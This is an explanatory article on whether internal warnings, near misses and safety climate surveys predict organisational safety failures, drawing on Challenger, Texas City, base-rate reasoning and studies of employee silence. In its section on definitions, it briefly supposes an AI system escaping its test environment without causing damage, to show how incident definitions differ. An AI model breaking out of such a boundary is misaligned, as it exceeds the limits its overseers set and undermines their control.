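# Do internal risk warnings predict later safety failures in organisations?

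## What a warning is, and what it means to predict a failure

After many disasters, investigators find that someone inside the organisation had warned of the danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart less than two minutes after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. The night before, engineers at the contractor responsible for the shuttle's solid rocket boosters had predicted that cold weather would lead to a catastrophic failure (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021, *Thinking Clearly with Data*). Managers at the contractor and at NASA set the prediction aside. Could a regulator or a board have read such warnings beforehand and known which organisations were heading for trouble?

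### Warnings, failures and near misses

A warning is a statement, made inside an organisation before a failure, that something is or may become unsafe. It may be a remark in a meeting, a call to a hotline or a comment in a staff survey. A risk memo is a written warning addressed to people with the power to act on it.

Safety researchers also often use the term "warning signs" for events. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, mentions an unusual cold-temperature incident at the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia. It happened before the plant's explosion, and the company should have treated it as a warning. In the stricter sense, the incident would have become a warning only once somebody at the plant noticed the danger and decided to speak up, even if an instrument had already logged it.

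A safety failure is an event that harmed people, property or outside systems, or that broke a limit set to prevent such harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Texas Department of Insurance repeats the usual American definition, in which a slight shift in time or position would have led to damage or injury. A harmless event that broke a limit counts as a failure, not a near miss.

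The part about limits matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. The OECD's full definition of an incident, which the website beSpacific reproduces, covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI system that gets out of its test environment but damages nothing would probably be a hazard under that wording, but it is a safety failure under the definition above because the test environment was a limit.

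### Safety culture and the indicators of it

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident (IAEA 1998). Under the agency's standard definition, given in its *Culture for safety*, an organisation has such a culture when safety issues get attention as an overriding priority. The definition in the 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors in the United States, adds that leaders and staff put safety ahead of competing goals.

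Outsiders cannot easily observe shared habits, so researchers ask employees. Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about the priority given to safety, and researchers use it as a measure of safety culture. The term first appeared in Zohar's investigation of safety attitudes in Israeli manufacturing, according to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, which also notes that researchers sometimes use "safety climate" and "safety culture" interchangeably. They are worth distinguishing because a questionnaire collects perceptions. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, an article on a survey for clinical staff, points out that questionnaires generally cannot measure behaviour, values or competence. A hospital ward could therefore score well on climate and still have bad habits.

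Climate scores and warning counts could both serve as leading indicators, which are measures taken before failures in order to forecast them. Lagging indicators, such as injury counts, record past failures. Hopkins found that even official documents use the two terms inconsistently. One measure he considered, in examining a guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, was the number of safety alarms that fail when tested. This is a leading indicator by the guide's formal definition, because a routine check found the fault, but a lagging one by its separate contrast between inputs and outcomes, because a failed alarm has already weakened the plant's defences. Near misses are also hard to classify. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that a near miss is itself the unwanted outcome of a failed barrier.

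Hopkins concluded that whether a safety indicator is labelled "leading" or "lagging" matters less than which hazard it tracks and whether the events are frequent enough to give a rate. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's recorded injury rate was one third of the industry average, but spills and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Both measures counted things that had already gone wrong, but only the spills were related to the risk of an explosion. A count of warnings needs the same scrutiny, because warnings come early by definition but it takes evidence to show whether they predict failures.

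### Three claims in one sentence

"Warnings predict disasters" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The naming claim is that a particular warning identified the failure that followed. Investigators can test it by comparing the warning with the cause of the failure. The Challenger engineers' warning passes this test. They worried about the O-rings, which sealed hot gas inside the boosters and were not certified for the low temperatures at launch. The presidential commission of inquiry found that they were right about the science. A true naming claim proves that somebody foresaw the failure, but it doesn't show how many equally well-argued memos predicted failures that never happened.

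The frequency claim is that organisations with more warnings fail more often. Testing it requires counts of warnings and failures from many organisations. The claim is plausible because staff in a dangerous workplace have more to warn about. But organisations with more warnings could also fail equally often or less often, because a high count may only reflect a high reporting propensity, which is the chance that an employee who sees a hazard reports it.

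The handling claim is that organisations which handle warnings badly fail more often. To test it, a researcher needs a record of what happened after each warning and a standard for judging the response. Nuclear regulation has one such standard, the "safety-conscious work environment". ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* describes it as one where managers review concerns promptly, rank them by potential significance and report back to the person who raised them. The NRC likewise lists prompt identification, full evaluation and correction of problems among the traits of a positive safety culture. If the handling claim is right, the number of warnings may matter very little, because a plant that resolves five hundred concerns could be safer than one that files five without acting on them.

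Accident inquiries tend to start with whether a warning named the failure and finish with how the organisation handled it. The Challenger commission concluded that NASA's management structure had let flight safety problems bypass key shuttle managers. That may well be correct, but it is a general claim about an organisation, and the commission had only one launch decision to judge it by. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler would have had the commission also ask whether engineers raised scientifically valid concerns before the many successful launches. Launches were complex and dangerous, so there may almost always have been a sound reason for serious worry. If so, a rule against launching over any valid objection would have grounded the shuttle permanently.

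### The two-by-two table

Answering the question about successful launches requires missing numbers, and the four-cell table below shows which ones. Its figures are invented and cover 200 organisation-years, where an organisation-year is one organisation observed for one year.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written warning | 9 | 133 | 142 |
| No written warning | 1 | 57 | 58 |
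| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all organisations that fail, warned or not, which here is 10 in 200, or 5%. The predictive value of a warning is the share of warned organisations that go on to fail, which is 9 in 142, or 6.3%. An inquiry looks only at the "Failure" column, so it accurately reports that nine of the ten failures, or 90%, came after a warning.

Reasoning from that column alone is selection on the outcome, which means studying only the organisations that failed and leaving out the ignored warnings at those that didn't. This is very common in writing about safety. According to *Near Misses*, a University of Utah notice to staff, most serious and catastrophic incidents came after warnings or near misses. Hopkins, citing Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, writes that warning signs precede virtually every major accident. Both statements may be true,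 but they give no information about warnings in the other 190 years.

In the invented group, the chance of failure is 5% overall and 6.3% after a warning, a difference that would hardly justify an inspection. The absence of a warning is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 1.7% (1 in 58), but that figure is based on a single failure. If two of the ten failures had come without a warning, the chances would be 5.6% after a warning and 3.4% without one.

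The 90% figure is also consistent with almost any relationship between warnings and failures. In every row of the next table, nine of ten failures have a warning, and only the number of warnings in uneventful years changes.

| Uneventful years with a warning | Chance of failure after a warning | Chance of failure without one |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 190 | 32% (9 of 28) | 0.6% (1 of 172) |
| 133 of 190 | 6.3% (9 of 142) | 1.7% (1 of 58) |
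| 171 of 190 | 5% (9 of 180) | 5% (1 of 20) |
| 181 of 190 | 4.7% (9 of 190) | 10% (1 of 10) |

In the top row, any board should act on a warning. In the row where 171 uneventful years had a warning, a warning is worthless as a forecast. In the bottom row, organisations with warnings are the safer ones. An inquiry that looks only at failures cannot tell which row it is in. A real case from medicine resembles the worthless one. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler report that about two thirds of back-pain sufferers in one British study had a nerve pressed by a bulging or herniated disc, and that about two thirds of people without back pain in an American study also had bulging or herniated discs.

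The general formula comes from medical testing, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, set it out. Let b be the base rate, s the share of failures that had a warning, and f the share of uneventful years that had one. Then:

predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose warnings precede 90% of failures (s = 0.9) but also occur in 70% of cases without a failure (f = 0.7), and 5% of all cases end in failure (b = 0.05). The probability of failure given a warning is then 0.045 divided by 0.71, or 6.3%. An inquiry supplies s but not f or b. The likelihood ratio, s/f, is the factor by which a warning multiplies the odds of failure, and here it is only about 1.3.

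A warning's predictive value also depends on the base rate. In Altman and Bland's example, 88% of abnormal liver scans were correct in a group where three quarters of the patients had an abnormality. If only a quarter had one, 45% of the abnormal results from the same scan would be correct. Disasters are much rarer than liver abnormalities in either group. If the base rate in the invented group were 1% instead of 5%, a warning of the same quality would have a predictive value of 1.3%. Because base rates differ, a predictive value from one industry does not carry over to another.

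Adding the missing cases can change a finding, as Geddes (1990) showed in political science. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, she argued that studying only the successes yields "only half the information needed". She tested the theory that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based it on fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which had repressed or co-opted their workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, a high-growth region. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

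Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler allow that failures alone can teach us something when we already know how common the supposed cause is in general, which is a reasonable defence of post-disaster inquiries. If engineers almost never predict a catastrophe in writing the night before a launch, then finding such a prediction before a disaster is strong evidence. This is a good argument for taking specific, urgent and unusual warnings more seriously than routine ones. But it depends on how rare such warnings are, which someone has to check by counting them.

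Some of the 133 warned years without a failure may be years in which managers listened and fixed the problem. Those warnings were useful, yet each of them lowers the predictive value. Splitting the warned years by how managers responded corrects for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers dealt properly with the warning in 112 of the 142 years, with 2 failures, and neglected it in the other 30, with 7 failures. The chance of failure is then 1.8% after good handling and 23% after bad. The handling claim would be strongly true in this group, even though the existence of a warning predicts almost nothing.

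### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses warnings recorded before the outcome. After a disaster, investigators search the failed organisation's files closely but not those of competitors that had no disaster, so they find more warnings where the failure happened. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known, can then make a vague remark look like a clear warning. For the same reason, whoever rates an organisation's response to a warning should not know the outcome.

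The channels that record warnings also have to be comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and how authorities enforce reporting. A difference in any of these could change the number of recorded warnings even if the danger stayed the same.

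The test also has to include organisations that did not fail. Geddes advises defining the whole group to which the hypothesis applies and, if it is too large to study in full, drawing cases from it at random. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, describes how debates about such bias get stuck on disagreement over the appropriate comparison group. For Challenger, that group might be every shuttle launch, every crewed launch or every risky engineering decision at NASA, and the share of uneventful cases that had a warning would differ for each.

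Finally, the researcher must define the failure in advance, or almost any later mishap can seem to confirm an earlier worry. Even simple events need a definition. Hopkins notes that the panel that reviewed BP's refineries after Texas City wanted the company to count fires, and had to specify that a short circuit in a 120-volt switch counts but a fire in an office rubbish bin does not. For the chemical industry, the CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* sets thresholds for two tiers of process safety event and treats near misses as a third.

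A strict definition of disaster leaves few disasters to count. Hopkins observes that a single site may go many years without a fatality, so its fatality rate is meaningless, although the rate for the whole industry may be informative. Researchers can pool many organisations or count something more frequent, such as leaks. If they count leaks, they test only whether warnings predict leaks, and they need a further argument to conclude that warnings predict explosions. Hopkins reports that many commentators have mistakenly made this kind of inference from the Heinrich triangle, a famous diagram that they read as proof that minor accidents are precursors of major ones.

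## Why warnings arise, go unheeded and look clear afterwards

The main theories of organisational failure hold that large failures develop slowly. If so, people near the danger should have many chances to notice it and speak up. It is less clear whether a regulator could use their warnings as a leading indicator, because the number of warnings also depends on who is willing to speak and how managers respond.

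### Incubation and latent conditions

The British sociologist Barry Turner set out the theory that disasters develop slowly in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He first studied public inquiries into three major disasters, then used inquiries into British accidents over eleven years for the book. *Barry Turner*, a 2023 review of his work, describes the sequence he found. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that fit those beliefs. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs build up, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences. The disaster follows, then the rescue, and finally a revision of the accepted beliefs, often through an inquiry's recommendations.

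Turner gave several reasons why staff miss or misread the early events. Rigid beliefs lead them to disregard complaints from outsiders. A decoy problem can draw attention away from a larger one, as personal injuries may have done at Texas City while the number of spills rose. Information gets lost in complicated situations, regulations go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

The psychologist James Reason described a similar build-up of latent conditions, weaknesses that earlier decisions have left in an organisation, such as a flawed design or a badly planned maintenance schedule. These can stay harmless for years. He contrasted them with active failures, the errors and violations of front-line workers. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains his best-known image, in which each barrier against a hazard is a slice of cheese. The holes in the slices open and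 close at random, and harm follows when they line up.

The frequency claim rests on the reasoning that an organisation with more holes has more accidents and gives its staff more to warn about. But Turner's theory predicts odd events more firmly than warnings. He restricted the incubation network to events that people miss or misperceive. If an incident's only cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he thought it more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster. The largest failures could therefore follow many strange events and only a few clear statements of danger.

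The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect even fewer useful warnings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, but that a substantial minority came from small failures that interacted in ways nobody expected. Staff can warn about each small failure, but they can hardly warn about an interaction they cannot foresee. Perrow also complained that accident investigations examine only systems that have had accidents. Turner's evidence has the same problem because he worked from inquiries. Every large organisation probably has some latent conditions, and neither Turner nor Reason estimates how often these lead to disaster.

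### Why employees say nothing

People who notice a danger may not mention it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees as a group to withhold information about problems. In their account, managers often fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that top management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. They therefore keep decisions to themselves, seldom ask for comments and show annoyance at bad news. Employees discuss this behaviour with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

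The belief that dissent is punished can spread even if it is wrong. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason and tell others. Employees could then become less willing to report problems, even in a department where no manager has punished anybody. Top managers may not realise that they lack information, and may mistake the silence for consensus.

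Morrison and Milliken offer fairly limited evidence of how common employee silence is. They cite a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. They also report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a related study of 40 full-time employees, so the two figures may come from the same interviews. That study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), points out that silence can be a sensible choice for someone who expects a manager to react badly. The share of people who have ever kept quiet is also a poor guide to the share of hazards that go unreported.

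### An experiment on who speaks up

People who didn't speak up about a risk may not admit it when asked later. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, watched people's behaviour instead. Participants thought they had joined a study of creativity. They read that a wooden plank could carry only a small load, then helped a research assistant test ideas that a previous participant had supposedly suggested. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs and sit or walk on it. The plank could actually hold at least 125 kg. The researchers recorded whether participants objected before anyone put weight on it.

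| Study | Task and stated limit | Worried people who spoke up | Unworried people who spoke up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (62 people told of the limit) | Sitting, 45 kg | 21 of 50 (42%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 (68 people analysed) | Sitting, 42 kg | 12 of 28 (43%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 3 (75 people) | Walking, 30 kg | 26 of 51 (51%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

In the first study, "worried" means that a participant's own estimates of weight and load implied that the plank would break. In the other two, participants said afterwards whether they had been concerned. In the first study, 20% of a control group who read nothing about a limit objected, compared with 40% of those who knew of the limit.

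About half of the worried people kept quiet, although they thought the plank might break under somebody. Some of those who spoke up said they had felt no concern (8 of 20 in the second study and 7 of 33 in the third). Many of the warnings in an organisation's files may likewise reflect routine caution rather than concern.

Around one participant in five misreported what they had done (23% in the second study and 19% in the third). Most of the errors in the second study were false claims to have raised a concern. The errors in the third study leaned the same way, but the difference could have been due to chance. Staff surveys that ask people whether they speak up will probably overstate how often they do.

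The evidence for Morrison and Milliken's explanation is mixed. In the third study, worried people who stayed silent were more afraid of seeming a trouble-maker or offending the assistant than those who spoke up. But they answered the questions afterwards, so some may have been using fear to explain their silence to themselves. The second study tested fear more directly by varying whether the assistant signalled a negative reaction to speaking up, and found no significant effect. It had fewer than 70 participants, so it could easily have missed one, and irritating a stranger is much less threatening than irritating a boss.

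A larger experiment with the plank suggests that silence is a matter of degree. In *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) tested 404 participants and searched their speech for "muted" concerns, such as a question or a hint instead of a clear objection. They tried making the hazard more obvious, making responsibilities clearer and encouraging people to speak. Each of these helped only at particular stages of the task, among people who were already concerned, and with speech about what they knew. The accompanying data paper, *Sounds of silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), reports that participants spoke an average of about 46 words each during the hazardous scene. A record that only notes whether somebody raised a concern would mostly miss the difference between a hint such as "how heavy are you?" and a clear objection such as "stop".

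### What a count of warnings measures

A simple model shows how reporting propensity affects a count of warnings. Let H be the number of hazards in a firm, p the reporting propensity and r the share of reported hazards that managers fix. Then:

reports = H × p

hazards left = H × (1 − p × r)

Two invented firms show what can happen over a year.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards at the start | 100 | 60 |
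| Share that staff report | 80% | 20% |
| Reports | 80 | 12 |
| Share of reported hazards that managers fix | 90% | 50% |
| Hazards fixed | 72 | 6 |
| Hazards left | 28 | 54 |

Firm A has almost seven times as many reports as Firm B. A regulator who saw only the reports would inspect Firm A, correctly assuming that it began the year with more hazards. By the end of the year, however, Firm B has nearly twice as many hazards left.

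The count would be a good guide to danger if both firms reported and fixed hazards at the same rates. If staff at Firm B also reported 80% of hazards and managers fixed 90% of those, it would have 48 reports and about 17 hazards left. Firm A, which has more reports, would then also be more dangerous. So a high count can mean more danger or less, depending on p and r, neither of which can be worked out from the count alone.

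A change within one firm is just as ambiguous. Suppose reports at Firm B double from 12 to 24 and managers still fix half of them. A new hotline may have raised the reporting propensity to 40%, in which case the number of unfixed hazards falls from 54 to 48. Or the number of hazards may have doubled to 120 while staff are as reluctant to report as before, which leaves 108 unfixed. The firm would record 24 reports and 12 repairs in both cases.

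To tell these cases apart, somebody has to estimate the reporting propensity from outside the reporting system. An inspector could walk round the site, list the hazards and check how many of them staff had already reported. If staff had reported two out of ten, the propensity would be about 20%. The estimate would be rough, because inspectors and staff notice different things and ten hazards is a small sample.

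In the model, every hazard is equally dangerous and every report is true. The model also keeps p and r separate, though in practice one probably affects the other. If Morrison and Milliken are right, staff at a firm that ignores reports learn that reporting is pointless, so p falls after r does. The number of warnings can then fall for years while unrepaired hazards accumulate, and a manager could easily mistake the fall for progress.

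### Warnings that prevent the failure they forecast

Fixing a hazard removes some of the evidence that the warning about it was right. Suppose engineers write 100 warnings, each about a fault with a 20% chance of causing a failure if nobody acts. Managers repair 80 of the faults, and the other 20 lead to about 4 failures. The warnings' predictive value, the share followed by a failure, is then only about 4%. It would be the same if managers had ignored 100 warnings about faults that each had a 4% chance of causing a failure. If managers had repaired all 100 of the original faults, the predictive value would be zero.

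Splitting the warnings by how managers responded, as in the two-by-two table, helps but does not make the comparison fair. Good managers repair the most serious faults first, so the warnings they leave aside tend to be weaker, and the failures that follow those warnings understate how dangerous the repaired faults were. Bad managers who ignore warnings may also neglect training and maintenance, which can cause failures unrelated to those warnings.

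The repair sometimes provides better evidence of whether a warning was correct. If a crew opens a pump and finds the crack an engineer described, the warning was correct even if the pump would not have failed that year. An organisation that records only whether a failure followed would log that warning as a false alarm, and the engineer might hesitate to write another.

### What people conclude once they know the outcome

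After a failure, a warning can look clearer than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed the basic effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). In one of his experiments, about a hundred people read an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. Everyone then judged from the account alone how likely each outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, and those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The bias persisted in further experiments, when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

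Knowing the outcome also changed which facts his readers thought relevant. An investigator who reads years of memos after an explosion is in much the same position. The memo about the valve that failed now seems important and those about other equipment seem irrelevant, although a manager who read them all at the time may have had no way to rank them. Turner saw this danger in his own work and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

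Outcomes also distort judgements of the person who made the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates judged decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Participants rated such decisions more highly when they turned out well than when they turned out badly, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. The participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect the ratings.

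Outside the laboratory, judging decisions by their results is sometimes reasonable, because an outsider usually knows less than the person who decided, and a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. But it means that if two managers set aside equally sound warnings, the lucky one may well be promoted and the other may face an inquiry.

Judging decisions by their outcomes matters most for later warnings when the outcome is a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, and only a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. In a third, the craft was lost. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful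 one.

In a second task, all participants were told that a likely sandstorm had a 40% chance of wrecking a Mars rover's wheels, and had to decide whether to drive through it. About three quarters of those who also knew that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

The risk was known, so the earlier luck was no reason to drive on. In a real plant nobody knows the exact risk, so past success is some evidence that it is low. Suppose an engineer thinks a procedure is equally likely to have a failure rate of 40% or 5%. After three safe runs, she should put the chance that the rate is 40% at about 20%. In a near miss, however, something did go wrong, and people who count it as a success lose that information. An organisation that does this repeatedly can slide into what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance,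 a term from a study of Challenger.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, with participants whose experience of such hazards varied. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. An engineer reporting a near miss would therefore do well to describe how close it came to disaster.

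### From the laboratory to the cockpit

None of these experiments took place in an established organisation. Nobody who objected to the plank risked a promotion or had to work with the assistant the next day, and 69 of the 75 people in the third study were students. Participants in the experiments on hindsight and near misses were given a settled set of facts, whereas colleagues in a real dispute may disagree about the facts. Many people in an organisation also read the same memo, and they may correct or reinforce each other's biases.

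The rates of speaking up in these experiments also cannot be used to estimate how often people speak up at work. In the third study, 51% of worried people spoke up, but Noort and colleagues had adjusted the task from one study to the next to get a roughly even split between speech and silence, which leaves room for later experiments to detect changes in either direction. Because the plank was safe, they could not test whether speaking up prevents harm, a limitation they acknowledge.

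Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents, with 14,128 turns of conversation. Crew members spoke up in all but two of the accidents, so complete silence does not explain most of these crashes. The paper cites earlier research in which people raised about 44% of their concerns, but that figure is not directly comparable, because it counts concerns rather than accidents in which somebody raised at least one.

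The researchers had expected crews to speak up more than people do in the laboratory, because the crews' own lives were at stake. Nobody has that motive to report a latent condition that might cause an accident in three years, so the cockpit results may be a poor guide to how readily office staff write risk memos. The results do give some support to the theory of silence, because how much crews spoke up varied with how colleagues responded to concerns and how far their national culture accepts inequalities of power.

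The study also selected on the outcome by leaving out normal flights and close calls, so it cannot show how often a warning saved an aircraft. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), comes closer to that question with an analysis of 412 incidents. When colleagues listened to concerns, teams recovered a shared understanding of the situation, and the incidents were less severe. This supports the claim that how warnings are handled matters, but only in cases where something had already gone wrong, because the analysis would not include a warning that prevented an incident.

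## Employee surveys and later accidents

A count of warnings depends on how many employees are willing to give one. A safety climate survey partly avoids this problem because the employer puts the same questions to all staff, including those who would never volunteer a concern. Employers can also run it before anything has gone wrong, both at sites that later have accidents and at sites that don't, so it is the nearest thing to a standing count of employee concern taken before the outcome. However, survey answers seldom identify a specific hazard, such as a particular pump, so surveys can test the frequency and handling claims but can hardly test the naming claim.

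### How researchers measure safety climate

Employees usually rate how far they agree with a list of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) used eight statements, including "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable". *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used twelve, most of them about how well a chemical site carries out its safety procedures. For example, employees rated whether their site prevents large backlogs, keeps its drawings up to date and corrects health and safety problems promptly. The statement about correcting problems came from a survey of BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion.

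Researchers average each person's ratings, then average those scores across each site. They also check that coworkers broadly agree, since otherwise the site has no shared view to measure. Bergman and colleagues studied 42 sites of a chemical company, where people at the same site agreed closely, but only about 2% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites. The average site scored 4.09 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so in a survey like this a few tenths of a point separate a high-scoring site from a low-scoring one. The site averages were still fairly stable, because about 180 people per site answered.

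An average score can also hide a disagreement between ranks. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers at nearly every organisation surveyed took a more favourable view than the people who did the work. If 20 managers give a site 4.6 and 80 workers give it 3.6, it has the same average as a site where everybody answers 3.8.

Questionnaires vary widely. The 29 that Beus, Payne and colleagues obtained for *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) had between 3 and 69 questions each. Four specialists judged whether the questions concerned an organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Some questions asked about other things, most often the danger of the job. Firefighters get hurt more often than clerks even under excellent managers, so a question about danger will strengthen the correlation with injuries without measuring safety climate.

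### Injuries before the survey and after it

Beus and colleagues combined the available studies in a meta-analysis, separating those that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. A negative correlation means that a better safety climate went with fewer injuries. The correlations are adjusted for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

| Order of measurement | Whose view of climate | Samples | Correlation |
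|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, then injuries | Group or site | 11 | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then survey | Group or site | 10 | −0.29 |
| Injuries, then survey | Individual | 32 | −0.16 |

For the missing combination, an individual's view followed by that person's injuries, they found a single study of 49 workers.

Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate score slightly better than the score predicted later injuries. One possible reason is that workers who see a colleague get hurt revise their opinion of the workplace at once, whereas climate can affect injuries only by changing how people behave. But Beus and colleagues call the gap very small, and each estimate comes from only about ten samples. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite, with climate more strongly correlated with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), although it mixed individual and group scores.

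Safety climate and injuries are related in both directions. In 42 of the 53 results that Beus and colleagues collected, the injuries happened before climate was measured, yet most of the original researchers treated them as an outcome of climate. A finding that poor climate "predicts" accidents may therefore reflect workers who rated their employer lower after an accident. Researchers still use designs that cannot separate the two directions. For example, *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) examined Korean workers at a single point in time.

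Survey scores can predict accidents even if accidents also affect the scores. If an accident lowers the score and the hazard behind it remains, the low score will still precede more accidents. But the survey may then add no predictive information beyond the accident log, which the employer already has.

The correlation also seems to vary widely between workplaces. For surveys followed by injuries, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. Among the parts of climate, employees' view of management's commitment to safety had the most consistent correlation with later injuries, at −0.30 with a much narrower range (−0.41 to −0.18). That gives the handling claim some support, since a committed management presumably responds to concerns. Better scores for safety procedures and safety communication preceded slightly more injuries,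 but only four small samples covered each.

A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. Suppose that 1% of sites have a serious failure in a given year, and that climate scores and sites' underlying risk both follow a bell curve and are correlated at this strength. About 2% of the worst-scoring fifth of sites would fail, compared with about 0.7% of the others. A regulator who oversaw 1,000 sites and inspected the worst-scoring 200 would visit about four of the ten that were going to fail, and 196 that were not. This is clearly better than choosing sites at random, but a poor score would be weak grounds for calling any one site unsafe.

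### One chemical company, before and after

Companies define accidents differently, which complicates studies that compare them. Payne and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a single multinational manufacturer, which surveyed its staff in 2007. They matched the answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites to each site's environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after it. These incidents are closer to the causes of a chemical disaster than cuts and falls are.

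Three of the twelve questions correlated to a statistically significant degree with any of these incidents. The question about routine housekeeping had the strongest correlation. Sites where staff thought housekeeping was good had fewer small fires and explosions in the following year (a correlation of −0.44), but they had also had fewer in the previous year (−0.40). The question about prompt correction of problems followed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.34 after the survey and −0.35 before it. Payne and colleagues concluded that climate was about as good a leading indicator as a lagging one.

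The pattern is less impressive given the number of tests. Twelve questions, three kinds of incident, four levels of severity and two years give 288 correlations. Of these, 15 were significant, 10 with past incidents and 5 with later ones. Chance alone would produce about 14 at the usual 5% threshold. All 15 were in the expected direction, and 14 involved the questions on housekeeping and prompt correction, which is some evidence of a real effect. But incidents of different kinds tend to occur at the same sites, so a single coincidence could produce several significant correlations.

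Some of the questions most directly about handling danger had little correlation with incidents. Whether operators felt able to shut equipment down when a safety device failed had almost no relationship with incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that staff at nearly every site felt able to act, which would leave too little variation to detect a relationship. That explanation fits this question poorly, because its scores varied between sites as much as those of any other question. Agreement that the site takes every incident seriously and investigates it also had no significant correlation with incidents.

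Survey answers may also go out of date within a year. Beus and colleagues had already found that the link between climate and later injuries was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. Bergman and colleagues therefore tested how long a survey keeps predicting injuries. They seem to have used the same 2007 survey, since both papers report 8,198 responses, so their results are a second analysis of one company, not independent confirmation.

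Researchers added up the incidents at each of 42 sites in 12 countries over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to two years. For each period, they calculated how much of the difference in incidents between sites the climate score explained, after allowing for the danger of the chemical process, the region, the mix of office and plant workers, and other factors. Minor incidents included first-aid injuries and damage under $10,000. More serious ones included broken bones and damage of $10,000 to $150,000.

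| Period after the survey | Minor incidents explained by climate | More serious incidents explained by climate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

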